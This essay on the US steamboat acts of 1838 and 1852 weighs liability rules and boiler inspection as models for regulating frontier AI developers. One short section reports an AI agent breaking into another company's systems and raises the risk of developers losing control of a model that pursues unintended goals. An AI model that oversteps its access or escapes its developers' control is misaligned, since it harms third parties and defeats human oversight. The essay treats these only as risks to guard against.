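# Strict liability and mandatory inspection for frontier AI, judged against the steamboat acts and early industrial hazard law

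## Boiler explosions, frontier AI and the two legal remedies

The United States Congress passed the two steamboat acts, on 7 July 1838 and 30 August 1852, to try to stop the boilers of steam vessels from exploding. The first was also the country's first federal safety regulation, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an economic history of the accidents by Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994). Congress changed the rules on who paid when a boiler burst and required owners to have their boats inspected before they could lawfully run them. It did not impose strict liability, which would have made owners pay for every explosion regardless of fault. That rule was applied to industrial hazards mostly later and through other law. A government that wants the companies building the most capable AI systems to spend more on safety could use any of these three measures, and the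 steamboat acts were an early trial of the first two.

### How a western-river boiler failed

Most of the explosions happened on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, then called the "western rivers." *The Future Of An Explosion*, in the magazine Invention & Technology, counts 185 there over about three decades, against 45 in the rest of the country. Part of the difference came from the rivers, which were shallow and fast. Boats needed a lot of power from a light engine, and builders got it by raising the steam pressure. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) puts eastern low-pressure engines at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch. Western engines began at 50 to 125 and had passed 200 by the mid-1850s. Their boilers were riveted cylinders of plate, typically 3/16 to 1/4 inch thick. On some boats the plate was so thin that people could see the boiler's sides move in and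 out as the engine's valves worked.

A western boat carried several such boilers side by side, up to seven in a typical battery, each about 32 feet long and 42 inches across. Hot gas from the fire passed through two iron tubes, or flues, that ran through the water inside each boiler. The water kept the flues strong by drawing off heat. Bernhardt reports that only about one inch of water stood above the flues, compared with some fourteen inches in a locomotive boiler.

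The danger was greatest at landings. Crews kept the fires going while passengers and freight moved on and off, because building up steam again took time. But the main drive shaft powered the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped when the boat did, and the boilers kept making steam without receiving new water. If the water fell below the tops of the flues, the exposed iron overheated and weakened, and a pressure it would normally have held could crush a flue or burst the shell. Part of the remaining water, which was far above its ordinary boiling point, then immediately turned to steam. By Bernhardt's estimate, a boiler at 200 pounds per square inch held the energy of about 300 pounds of dynamite.

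Tilting made matters worse. In March 1840, the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that passengers rushed to one side of the boat at a stop, which drained water from the higher boilers into the lower ones and left the upper flues dry over a live fire. The committee also reprinted British figures in which 19 of 23 explosions happened while the vessel was stopping or as the engine started. The eventual fix was the "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat stood still and came into wide use in the years just before 1852.

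Steamboat men knew that low water and explosions went together, but they disagreed about why. The Senate committee thought that water washing back over red-hot flues made a sudden burst of steam. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, had already tested a similar idea with federal money between 1831 and 1836. Its experimenters found instead that the more water they injected into a boiler full of overheated steam, the further the pressure fell. Thomas Bakewell of Cincinnati gave a simpler explanation in *Explosion of the Steamer Redstone* (1852). He argued that boilers burst because the steam pressure exceeds what the metal can hold, and that low water contributes only by heating and weakening the metal. This fits the Institute's tests better, and it means that a boiler with plenty of water could also explode. Bakewell thought this had happened on the *Redstone*.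 In April 1852 a hard wind pinned the boat against the Kentucky shore, and the engine stuck as the crew tried to go ahead. The steam they had been holding for departure had nowhere to go, and two of the three boilers burst.

Running a boiler at high pressure was not always reckless. Engineers who disabled a safety valve were often keeping power in reserve, because a boat short of power in a swift current could hit rocks or another vessel.

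### The *Moselle* and the death toll

The explosion that moved Congress was that of the steamboat *Moselle* on 25 April 1838. The boat was less than a month old and already among the fastest on the rivers. According to Ohio Memory's *The Steamboat Moselle Disaster*, it left Cincinnati heavily loaded and stopped about a mile upriver, at Fulton, for more passengers. Isaac Perrin, the captain and owner, kept the boilers at full steam during the stop because he wanted to race past the city front and overtake a boat that had just left. All four boilers exploded about thirty feet from the shore. Perrin died with many of the passengers, a large number of them German and Irish emigrants travelling on deck.

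Counts of the dead from the *Moselle* explosion differ. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, takes 81 from an 1856 steamboat directory, the Senate committee listed 120, and Langlois and colleagues give 151. Accounts of the cause also differ. Newspapers blamed low water. Bakewell, who examined the wreckage, found the lead seals between two of the boilers unmelted and reasoned that the water must have covered the flues, or nearly so. Bakewell had a theory to defend, but unmelted lead above a furnace is good evidence. If Bakewell was right, the *Moselle* exploded because it held too much steam for too long at a landing.

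Two other boiler explosions within the same three months each killed more than a hundred people, as Voulgaris recounts in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*. The *Oronoko* exploded four days before the *Moselle*, and the *Pulaski* exploded in June. The Senate had already passed a bill that year, and the House now followed.

The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people across the United States from 1816 to 1848. That may be too high, since David Denault, who went back through the ship registers in 1993, arrived at 2,221 for roughly the same years. Explosions were a leading cause of death on the water by either figure. Explosions and collapsed flues accounted for 886 of the 1,921 steamboat accident deaths that the Senate committee could trace in 1840.

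### Who owned the boats and who bore the harm

Small groups owned most western boats. In 1840 about half the boats had two to four owners, 17 percent had one, and the rest had five or more, according to figures that Langlois and colleagues take from Hunter. The owners were merchants, boatbuilders and others in the river trade, and hardly any incorporated before the 1850s. The captain often held a share and often knew less about running a steamboat than the crew did. A pilot steered, and an engineer ran the boilers. The engineer might have served an apprenticeship of only three months, because the trade grew faster than the supply of people who understood it.

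Opponents of regulation argued that owners and engineers already had every reason to be careful, since owners lose their boats in an explosion and engineers lose their lives. The Senate committee replied that owners worked through agents whom they judged by the dividends, that insurance "diminishes their hazard, without abating that of the public," and that engineers grew used to danger.

Economists now call this problem an external cost, meaning harm that an activity does to people other than those who profit from it. In an invented example, keeping steam up at the dock saves an owner $10 in time and fuel at each landing, but adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of an explosion that would destroy the owner's $20,000 boat and do $180,000 of harm to other people. On average, the added risk costs the owner $4 a landing and other people $36. An owner who counts only the $4 will keep steam up and gain $6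 a landing, even though the practice costs $30 more than it saves when the harm to others is included. Insurance reduces the owner's $4 loss if the premium doesn't depend on what the engineer does at landings.

How much of the harm was external depends on who was hurt. Passengers paid fares and could in principle avoid a boat with a bad reputation, which gave owners some reason to protect them, though bored passengers sometimes urged the captain to race. People on the wharf and on other boats had no such influence over owners. When the *Knoxville* blew up at New Orleans in December 1850, one of its boilers flew through the cabin of the *Martha Washington* and landed in the ladies' cabin of a third boat, and its iron safe struck a fourth. Langlois and colleagues doubt that the unregulated trade was failing as badly as older histories assume, since explosions per mile travelled were falling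 well before 1852. If they are right, the external harm was smaller than those histories imply, but it still fell on bystanders like those near the *Knoxville*.

### One explosion under three liability rules

In November 1849 the steamboat *Louisiana* exploded while leaving, or about to leave, a New Orleans wharf. About thirty feet away, an enslaved man was weighing freight at another boat's scales. He was hit in the side, breathed in hot ash or something like it, and died in hospital the next day. Alice Matilda Porée, who enslaved him, sued the *Louisiana*'s captain, Cannon, for $1,000 as the value of lost property, and the trial court awarded her $900. The Supreme Court of Louisiana upheld the award in *Porée v. Cannon* (1859), in an opinion by Chief Justice Merrick.

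Under a rule of negligence, a defendant pays only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and the person suing has to prove the failure. Cannon's lawyers argued the case on this basis. They said that the engineer on duty was sober and careful, and that inspectors had passed the boilers within the previous six months. They also suggested that something like electricity might build up inside boilers however much care was taken, and that a captain had no power over the engineer anyway. Porée's evidence was scraps of metal: a connecting joint burnt out for about two feet, collapsed flues, and iron with a bluish colour. Engineers who examined the pieces read them as signs of low water and great heat. That might have been enough to prove negligence, but the man who knew how much water the boilers held was dead.

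A presumption of negligence shifts that burden. The court takes the accident itself as proof of carelessness unless the defendant shows otherwise. Congress had put such a rule into the 1838 *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, and that rule decided the case. Porée had to show that the boiler burst and that the bursting killed the man. Cannon then had to show that nobody on the boat had been careless, but could not. Merrick thought the physical evidence pointed to low water in any event, and that judges could safely presume a sound and well-managed boiler does not explode.

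Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm caused, however careful the crew was. If this rule had applied to the *Louisiana*, Cannon would have owed damages even after proving that the boilers were sound, the water high and the engineer faultless. The electricity theory would not have been a defence even if it had been true.

The rules therefore give different results for two kinds of explosion. If nobody can establish the cause, the victim bears the loss under negligence, and the owner bears it under either of the other rules. There must have been many such cases, since explosions tended to kill the engineer and scatter the boiler. If the owner can prove due care, only strict liability makes the owner pay. American judges treated inferring negligence from an explosion and imposing strict liability as separate steps. In *Dunlap v. Steamboat Reliance*, a Georgia case of 1880,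 Woods held that an explosion was prima facie evidence of negligence, but also that carriers are "not insurers" of their passengers' lives. Two years later, in *Rose v. Stephens & Condit Transp. Co.*, a federal court in New York allowed the same inference for injured people who had no dealings with the boiler's owner.

### Payment after harm and permission before it

All three rules are forms of liability, so courts act only after somebody is hurt and sues. The rules affect safety before then because owners who expect to pay have a reason to take precautions. In the example above, an owner who expects to be charged the other $36 will let the steam down at the dock, or buy a doctor pump if that is cheaper. No official has to know which is better. But the strength of the threat depends on how likely a victim is to sue, prove the case and find an owner with money.

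Under licensed inspection, by contrast, the activity is lawful only after an authorised inspector has examined and approved it. An unsafe boat should therefore never leave the dock, whether or not its owner could pay for a disaster. This depends on the inspector knowing what to look for and having a way to find it. The best tool for boilers was the hydrostatic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with cold water above its working pressure and sees whether it holds. A boiler that fails this way leaks or splits without scalding anybody. But the inspector cannot tell from the test whether the engineer will keep enough water in the boiler at the next landing. According to the evidence before Merrick's court, the *Louisiana* would have passed an inspection on the day it exploded.

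### The frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public ones, with Chinese companies such as Moonshot some months behind. The harms at issue are those to third parties, who neither own the company nor buy from it. AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks independently, can break into other people's systems, as OpenAI's did to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A model can help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers could also lose control of a system, so that it pursues goals they did not intend and nobody manages to stop it. Much like the steamboat owner at the dock, a developer that shortens its safety tests to release a model sooner benefits from the time saved, while other people bear most of the added risk.

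The question is whether strict liability or mandatory inspection made steamboat owners invest more in safety, and which could make frontier AI developers do so now. Safety investment here means money, staff or delay that makes harm less likely or less severe, which excludes even expensive paperwork if it does neither.

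## What the steamboat acts made owners pay for

In the two steamboat acts, the U.S. Congress addressed liability for explosions through separate clauses, each covering only certain people, losses and kinds of fault. Neither act contained a general rule that owners pay for explosions, so the details of these clauses determined how much of the harm an owner could expect to pay for.

### The clauses of 1838

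Section 13, the presumption of negligence that decided *Porée v. Cannon*, was the broadest clause. It applied to every suit against steamboat owners for injury to people or property from a burst boiler, a collapsed flue or any other harmful escape of steam. The victim did not have to be a passenger, or even aboard. To rebut the presumption, the owner had to prove that neither he nor anyone he employed had been negligent, so hiring a good engineer was no defence if the engineer had been careless. Under this rule, Merrick thought it "needless to inquire" whether Captain Cannon could have prevented the injury.

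Owners found the presumption hard to rebut, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steamboat New World et al. v. King* (1853) shows. In June 1851 a boiler flue burst on the *New World* between Sacramento and San Francisco, and the steam disabled Frederick King for life. King had been a waiter on the boat and was travelling free, as was customary for steamboat men. The owners had a respectable case. A state inspector had allowed the boat 40 pounds of pressure per square inch and a federal inspector had allowed 35. The owners said the pressure was 23, and nobody disputed the engineer's skill. They also argued that a passenger who paid no fare could recover only for gross negligence.

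But a rival boat, the *Wilson G. Hunt*, was a quarter of a mile behind, and the first boat to reach Benicia would pick up 25 to 50 passengers. A passenger saw the engineer run to a window ten or fifteen times to look back at it. The owners called seven of the crew as witnesses, and only the pilot denied that the boats were racing. Justice Curtis decided that they were racing and that this made the owners' burden much heavier. He would not accept the racers' own evidence as proof that they had been careful. He also held that the presumption protected King whether or not he had paid a fare. King kept the $2,500 the trial court had awarded him.

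Chief Justice Salmon Chase later raised the standard further in *The Highland Light*, an 1867 U.S. Circuit Court case. An owner's proof had to "exclude any reasonable belief" that negligence of any kind had contributed to the accident. In practice this was close to strict liability, unless the owner had surviving witnesses and could show the court that the boiler was sound.

Section 6 was much narrower. It required owners and masters to employ enough "experienced and skilful engineers". If they did not, it made them responsible for damage to passengers' property from an explosion or a breakdown of the machinery, but not for injuries to the passengers themselves. Chase suspected that Congress had changed the bill partway through, and thought that the presumption in section 13 had superseded section 6. That seems right for explosions, since section 13 already covered property. Section 6 still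 had some use where an engine broke down without releasing steam.

Section 12, the criminal clause, was the harshest. Any "captain, engineer, pilot, or other person employed on board" whose misconduct, negligence or inattention killed someone on the vessel was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour. Prosecutors had to prove little. In *The Henry Clay* (1852), a U.S. District Court judge told a New York grand jury that failing to regulate the fires or steam properly was enough if someone died as a result. *United States v. Farnham*, a U.S. Circuit Court case of January 1853, established that the government need not show wilful misconduct and that a captain was responsible for the engineer's work as well as his own. In *United States v. Collyer et al* (1855), another Hudson case, the same court accepted an indictment that mostly repeated the statute's wording.

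Section 12 did not name owners, however. A captain who held a share in the boat could go to prison for his conduct as captain, but a merchant who owned the rest and stayed ashore could not. The heaviest penalty in the act therefore applied to the people already most likely to die in an explosion. If the danger of being scalded to death did not make an engineer careful, the prospect of a trial probably added little. It would have meant more to an owner who was in no physical danger. Congress seems to have come to agree, because in 1871 it extended the manslaughter clause to owners and inspectors whose fraud, connivance, misconduct or breach of the law caused a death.

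The 1838 act also fined owners $500 for running without a licence. It fined a master $200 each time he stopped the boat without opening the safety valve to keep the steam pressure down, a rule aimed directly at the danger at landings. Half of each fine went to whoever reported the offence and half to the government, so victims received none of the money.

### What Congress added in 1852

The U.S. act of 30 August 1852 added three civil clauses for passengers and their baggage. The most important, the breach clause in section 30, made the master, the owner and the vessel itself liable for the full damage if an explosion, fire, collision or other accident injured a passenger. They were liable only if the harm came from a failure to comply with the act or from a known defect in the hull or steam machinery.

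The value of this clause to passengers depended on how many duties the act imposed, and it imposed many. It regulated the quality of boiler iron, the maximum boiler pressure, the number of pumps and lifeboats, the depth of water over the flues and the licensing of engineers. A passenger who could trace an injury to a breach of any of these duties did not have to argue about what a reasonable owner would have done, because Congress had already decided that. But an owner who had complied with every duty and knew of no defect owed nothing under this clause, even if the boiler was defective.

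Another clause, in the eleventh paragraph of section 9, dealt with owners who ignored an inspector. Besides the yearly inspection, inspectors had to look over boats as they came and went. An inspector who found a dangerous defect gave the master written notice of the repairs needed. The master could appeal to the local board, and then to a supervising inspector. If he kept running the boat while the order stood, he and the owner were liable for any damage to passengers from the defects in the notice. The signed and dated notice also gave the passenger's lawyer better evidence than pieces of the boiler.

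Section 28 is the only clause in either act that explicitly imposed strict liability. It applied to steamers that ran only on rivers. If the pilot on watch thought it unsafe to go on because of darkness, fog or something else, or the engineer on watch thought so because of an accident to the machinery, the boat had to anchor or tie up as soon as it prudently could. The commander could overrule the warning and continue, but he and the owners then had to pay for all injury to passengers and baggage from that danger, and "no degree of care or diligence" could excuse them.

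This rule was ingenious because it gave the decision about safety to the person who could see the water gauge, and made the owner pay if the commander overruled that person. Its obvious weakness was that it took effect only if the pilot or engineer spoke up, and both worked for the owner. An engineer who had let the water run low was especially unlikely to announce it. Congress required engineers to report defects to the inspectors or lose their licences, but that duty did not extend to arguing with the captain during a voyage. Section 28 would not have covered explosions like that of the *Louisiana*, where the evidence pointed to low water and nobody gave a warning.

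The new criminal clauses punished dangerous acts whether or not anyone died. Anyone who deliberately weighed down a safety valve, or otherwise raised a boiler's pressure above its certified limit, owed $200 and could go to prison for up to eighteen months, even if nothing burst. This clause covered everyone concerned "directly or indirectly", so it could have applied to an owner who gave the order from shore. If the water fell to less than three inches above the flue, the engineer owed $100, and so did a master who had ordered or tolerated it, unless the cause was an unavoidable accident. An explosion that followed could add six to eighteen months in prison. A master who knowingly ran a boat that did not match its certificate faced a fine of up to $100 or two months in prison.

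Section 30 also let anyone hurt by a careless engineer or pilot sue him personally. Few people probably did, since an engineer had even less money than an owner.

The 1852 act did not cover much of the steamboat traffic. It exempted ferries, tugs, towboats and small canal steamers, and its main requirements were for vessels carrying passengers, although a freight boat could explode just as violently beside a crowded wharf.

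### Whether the presumption survived 1852

The 1852 act appears to have left the presumption of negligence in place, although Langlois and colleagues write that it removed the presumption at the owners' urging. The owners may well have asked for this, but no section of the 1852 act mentions section 13 of the 1838 act, which contained the presumption. Section 44 repealed only those parts of older laws that the new act suspended or that were "inconsistent" with it, and the two rules are compatible. The new act's breach clause made owners liable for breaking the act, while the presumption determined who had to prove negligence. The 1852 act was also titled as an amendment, and its first section used the $500 penalty from the 1838 act, which Congress would hardly have done if it meant to repeal the whole 1838 act. Langlois and colleagues also note that the old inspection system still applied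 to boats without passengers.

In *Curran v. Cheeseman* (1870), heard in the Ohio Superior Court in Cincinnati, Judge Taft held that an owner who complied with the act still had to run the boat with care. The owners had claimed a complete defence because their boiler iron had the required thickness and they had met every other requirement of the act. This was a version of the argument that Congress, by setting out in detail what owners must do and when they must pay, had defined the whole of their liability. Taft held that Congress had not repealed the presumption, either expressly or by implication. He thought a statute that let owners escape responsibility for negligence without clearly saying so would be "remarkable".

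Taft relied partly on the Supreme Court's decision for King, but it supports him less than he supposed. The *New World* exploded fourteen months before the 1852 act passed, so the old law would have governed that case in any event. *The Highland Light* is better evidence, because Chase applied the 1838 presumption and the 1852 breach clause to the same death and treated them as parts of one scheme.

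The presumption ended in 1871, when Congress repealed both steamboat acts by name. The replacement act kept the strict clause in section 42 and the breach clause in section 43 but attached no presumption to either. Judges then reached much the same result without a statute. In *Posey v. Scoville and others* (1881), a U.S. Circuit Court in Louisiana treated the explosion of the *Bonnie Lee* as prima facie evidence of negligence. It also found actual negligence, because the men running the boat had replaced a burnt boiler plate without having the boiler retested.

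The 1838 presumption may not have changed much for passengers. In *Stokes v. Saltonstall* (1839), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the overturning of a stagecoach as prima facie evidence that the driver had been careless, and judges would probably have treated a burst boiler the same way even without the statute. People who had no dealings with the boat gained more. The statute gave them a presumption of negligence in 1838, while the New York court in *Rose* still had to justify one from general principles in 1882.

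The presumption was not repealed until after 1852, so it was in force both before and after that year. Any change in the explosion rate after 1852 must therefore have come from something else.

### Why little money changed hands

A rule that puts the burden of proof on owners costs them nothing if nobody sues, and Langlois and colleagues report that few people did. They attribute this mainly to attitudes to lawsuits at the time and to owners' lack of money. The boat was probably many owners' most valuable possession, and the explosion that created the claim often destroyed it. Because so few of these businesses were corporations, an injured passenger could in principle pursue the partners' other property, and some of the merchants among them must have had money. But it would have been hard for an injured emigrant to find several part-owners in different river towns and prove a case against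 them.

The law had a larger gap for deaths, which were the reason Congress had acted. At common law, a claim for personal injury ended when the injured person died, and the family had no claim of its own. The 1838 act set out how courts should decide whether an owner had been negligent, but it did not give families a right to sue. Before the states passed their own statutes, an owner could therefore owe $2,500 to one scalded survivor and nothing to the families of everyone who had died in the same explosion.

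In *Porée v. Cannon*, Alice Porée collected damages for the man killed beside the *Louisiana* because the law treated him as her property, and owners could always sue for damage to their property. If he had been free and had died in a common-law state without a death statute, his family would have got nothing.

Parliament changed the English rule in 1846 with Lord Campbell's Act, which made wrongdoers pay damages to the families of people they killed. American states followed, including Ohio in 1851, and in 1867 Chase said that many states had similar laws. *Bradley v. Northern Transportation Co* shows how the state and federal rules worked together. A boiler explosion had killed Murphy, a ship's cook, and the administrator of his estate sued for the widow and children. The trial judge told the jury that the family had to prove its case by the weight of the evidence. The Ohio Supreme Court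 held that this was a mistake and ordered a new trial. Ohio's statute gave the family a claim, and the 1838 act gave them a presumption of negligence, so they were entitled to win even if the evidence was evenly balanced.

The Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 does not explain the lack of payments by river boat owners, because Congress excluded vessels used "in rivers or inland navigation" until 1886. The act capped what a shipowner owed at the value of the owner's interest in the ship and its pending freight charges, as long as the owner had not known of or taken part in the fault. The vessel is valued after the accident, so one blown to pieces would be worth close to nothing. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, traces the act to a wish to put American shipowners on an equal footing with foreign ones, after the Supreme Court held the owner of the *Lexington* liable for a lost cargo of coin.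 An owner on the Mississippi had no statutory cap at any time while the two steamboat acts were in force, and was protected instead by having nothing worth seizing.

The cap and the breach clause of 1852 are both still law. The cap is in the U.S. Code's *General limit of liability*. The breach clause is in *Liability to passengers*, which makes owners liable for injuries to passengers caused by a breach of the vessel safety rules or a known defect, and exempts that liability from the cap. In support of the exemption, the code's notes cite an 1896 appeal over the boiler explosion on the *Annie Faxon*. The phrase "full amount of damage", which Congress chose in 1852, therefore protected passengers more later in the century than it did when it was written.

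Claims also took years to resolve. King waited about two and a half years for a final decision. Porée won in the trial court two years after the explosion, but the appeal stayed on the Louisiana court's delay docket for most of the 1850s, and the case ended almost ten years after the man's death.

The invented steamboat owner in the earlier example gains $6 at each landing by keeping the steam up, so the threat of damages must cost him at least that much to change his mind. With a 1 in 5,000 chance of an explosion at each landing, he must expect to pay about $30,000 if one happens, out of $180,000 of harm to other people. But if the families of the dead can't sue, most of the survivors don't, and the explosion destroys his $20,000 boat, he is unlikely to expect to pay anywhere near that much. He will keep the steam up, even with the burden of proof against him.

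### Passengers, crew and bystanders

Passengers gained the most. After 1852 they could rely on the presumption and all three of the new civil clauses. They could also claim against the boat itself, which a court could seize, and this mattered when the owners were far away or short of money. Seizure helped most when the boat was still afloat, perhaps after a burst flue, and much less when all the boilers had exploded together. In practice the acts moved accident costs onto owners mainly when a passenger survived, went to court and found an owner with money or a boat that still had value.

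The crew were in a much weaker position, although they stood closest to the boilers. None of the 1852 civil clauses against owners covered them. The fellow-servant rule also barred employees from suing their employer for an injury caused by another employee. On a steamboat the careless person was usually the engineer, so the rule could stop an injured deckhand or cook from suing the owner.

In *The Highland Light*, the widow and son of William Price, a hand killed by escaping steam, sued the vessel. Chase found that the owners had not disproved negligence. He also doubted, without deciding, that the fellow-servant rule applied, since the 1838 act did not distinguish between hands and other people on board. But the family lost because he read the breach clause as allowing only passengers to claim against the vessel. They should have sued the owners personally. Chase ended by hoping that the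 owners would make them "some voluntary and benevolent compensation".

Bystanders had only the presumption. The *Louisiana* case showed that this was a strong right, and it protected people who could not choose a safer boat or refuse to board. But when Congress legislated again in 1852, it gave all the new rights against owners to passengers, who at least had a contract with the owner and some choice about whom to travel with. Apart from changes in state wrongful-death law, a dock worker hit by a flying boiler in 1853 had the same claim against the boat's owner as in 1839.

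## How steamboats were inspected and what happened to the explosion rate

Congress required inspections in both the 1838 and 1852 steamboat acts, and the second act changed the inspections far more than the liability rules. After it passed, explosions on the western rivers fell by about two-thirds. That drop is the best evidence from the steamboat era that a legal remedy worked, but several other things were changing on the rivers at the same time.

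### Inspection under the 1838 act

Under the 1838 act, a steamboat's owner or master applied to the federal district judge for an inspection. The judge appointed one or more "skilled and competent" inspectors, who could have no stake in making steam engines or boilers. They examined the hull once a year and the boilers every six months, and the owner paid each inspector five dollars a visit. An inspector who thought the boilers "sound and fit for use" signed two certificates giving that opinion and the boilers' age. The owner posted one on board and delivered the other to the customs collector, who issued the boat's licence. An owner who skipped the inspection lost the licence and owed the $500 penalty for running without one.

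The U.S. Congress set no standard for boiler strength and required no particular test, so an inspector could approve boilers just by looking them over. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a hydrostatic test. Congress had known about the test for years. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, a history of federal administration in the period, describes an 1832 House bill that would have required a hydrostatic test every three months, at three times the boiler's permitted pressure. The committee that drafted the bill doubted that regulation would work, and the bill never became law.

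In 1848 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reported to the Senate what customs collectors and others had told him about the inspection system. They said the judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and engines, so a captain with a bad boiler could look for an inspector who knew only about hulls. A captain whose route crossed several districts could also choose the most lenient inspector. Because inspectors competed for the five-dollar fees, a strict one would have lost business to the others. Burke's informants thought the inspections had become little more than a tax on steamboats.

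The penalties were no more effective. Mashaw reports only eighteen federal prosecutions in the act's first ten years. Nine ended in convictions, and six of those convicted later had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness.

Where Congress did give exact instructions, it sometimes got the engineering wrong. It required iron rods or chains instead of rope for steering, which made the boats so hard to handle that Congress dropped the rule in 1843. Burke also heard that opening the safety valve by hand at a stop, as the act required, could set off an explosion.

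### What the Franklin Institute found out

Congress had better engineering advice than the 1838 act reflects. The Franklin Institute's experiments of 1831 to 1836 are often considered the first federally funded scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led a team that blew up test boilers in a quarry outside Philadelphia. The team disproved a popular theory that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

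This last result supports hydrostatic testing, because if a weak boiler can give way under steady pressure, an inspector can find it by slowly raising the pressure with cold water. The Institute also studied the quality of boiler iron, the small taps that engineers opened to check the water level, and alloys that melted when a boiler got too hot. Congress dealt with all three in 1852.

Few people on the rivers read the results at the time. The Institute published them in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of the patent commissioner's report, which included long extracts from them. Langlois and colleagues treat that year as when steamboat men could have learned the basic science of boilers.

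### The inspection service of 1852

In 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced the inspectors appointed by judges with salaried ones. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors at $1,500 a year. The supervising inspector, the customs collector and the district judge together chose two local inspectors for each of 25 ports, one for hulls and one for boilers. Local inspectors' salaries ranged from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspection, depending on the size of the boat, but they paid the collector, so a local inspector earned the same whether he passed a boat or refused it.

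The boiler inspector tested each boiler before its first use and every year after that. Congress's standard was a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron plate, with a permitted working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch. The inspector tested such a boiler with cold water at 165 pounds, one and a half times its working pressure. A boiler that barely passed could lose a third of its strength before it would burst at its permitted pressure.

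Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with the standard one. In a cylindrical boiler, the steam pulls on the plate with a stress of

pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × plate thickness).

At a pressure of 110 pounds, the metal in the standard boiler is under a stress of 9,240 pounds per square inch. A boiler 48 inches across, made of the same plate, reaches that stress at about 96 pounds, so an inspector following the rule would have allowed it a working pressure of 96 pounds and tested it at 144.

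The inspectors also checked for the main danger at landings by confirming that the pumps could keep the water at least four inches above the flues "whether such vessel is in motion or not". A pump that ran only off the main shaft could not do that when the boat was stopped, so in practice the owner needed a doctor pump or an equivalent. Each boat needed gauges for water and steam. The inspectors could also put one safety valve entirely beyond the crew's control if they thought it necessary. Boilermakers had to use plates stamped with the manufacturer's name and the quality of the iron, or face a $500 penalty. Anyone who forged a stamp could go to prison for up to two years.

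If the boat passed, both inspectors swore to a detailed certificate. *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein 1992) describes the certificates as large printed sheets that also set the limits of the boat's route, with copies for display on board. An inspector who wilfully certified something false faced a fine of up to $500, up to six months in prison, or both. If the boat failed, the inspectors had to give their reasons in writing. No other board could inspect it until the owner had dealt with their objections, so an owner turned down by one board could no longer look for a more lenient one. The owner could appeal to the supervising inspector, who re-examined the case.

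Engineers and pilots now needed a licence renewed each year. The inspectors examined an engineer's character, habits, knowledge and experience. If an engineer later endangered lives, the inspectors could summon witnesses, take testimony under oath and revoke the licence. Anyone who employed an unlicensed engineer or pilot owed a $100 penalty. Inspectors also looked over boats between the yearly tests, which let them see how crews ran the boats.

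The supervising inspectors first met in October 1852 and had forms and rules ready when the act took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853. They also chose a design for the test pumps, which the Navy yard in Washington agreed to make. Congress let inspectors give up to ninety days' grace to owners who lacked equipment through no fault of their own. Newspapers soon reported suspended licences and failed inspections.

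Politics limited the service from the beginning. In a letter in *The New Steamboat Law* (Scientific American, August 1853), an engineer who had worked for the act explained that its drafters had wanted to cover ferries, tugs and small canal boats. They exempted them because they thought the House would otherwise reject the whole bill, given the opposition of "Mr. Vanderbilt and others". He also complained that the new administration had replaced good supervising inspectors for party reasons. Two of the replacements reportedly could not have stopped a steamboat's engines. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* criticised the New York inspectors for being lenient with owners.

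The limit on working pressure was also hard to enforce. Bernhardt, who read the Treasury's correspondence with its inspectors, found that western crews usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch. Inspectors were content if they could keep the pressure down to 170. Even 175 pounds exceeded the 165 used in the cold-water test, leaving no safety margin.

### Explosions before and after each act

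The supervising inspectors reported in November 1853 that explosions had fallen to a fifth of their earlier yearly rate and that deaths had fallen by 75 percent. They would not say whether the law or luck was responsible, and one year of figures from the people running the system could not have shown which it was.

Langlois and colleagues compiled a much longer series, estimating explosions and deaths on the western rivers for every year from 1825 to 1860 and dividing them by traffic in person-miles (one passenger or crew member carried one mile). Multiplying their rates by their traffic estimates gives the number of explosions and deaths, which can be used to compare whole periods and to measure explosions against the size of the fleet.

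| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Explosions a year per 100,000 tons of steamboats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 21.1 | 246 | 15.9 |
| 1839–44 | 48 | 366 | 9.9 | 76 | 9.3 |
| 1845–52 | 103 | 1,191 | 8.6 | 99 | 9.9 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 | 3.0 |

The rate per person-mile more than halved after the first act passed in 1838, but it had been about as low in 1831 and 1832 as it was in the 1840s. It rose from 1833, and Congress acted near the peak, when some fall was likely with or without a new law. Langlois and colleagues tried a variable for the 1838 act in their statistical model but left it out because they never found a significant effect. This result is unsurprising given how the inspections worked.

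The drop after 1852 is harder to dismiss as a return to normal, because the explosion rate in 1852 was not unusually high. The rate fell by almost three-quarters in 1853, and every year from 1853 to 1860 had fewer explosions per person-mile than any earlier year in the series.

Their model tries to separate the effect of the act from other changes:

log of the accident rate = constant + trend over time + effect of the fleet's average age + effect of crowding + effect of the 1852 act.

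The last term applies only to the years from 1853. Its coefficient for explosions is -1.049. Because the model uses natural logarithms, this multiplies the explosion rate by e^-1.049, or 0.35, a fall of about 65 percent. The coefficient for deaths is -1.755, which corresponds to a fall of about 83 percent. Both coefficients are statistically significant, but the estimate for deaths is less reliable because deaths depend heavily on whether a boiler happens to burst on a crowded boat, and the model explains less than half of their variation.

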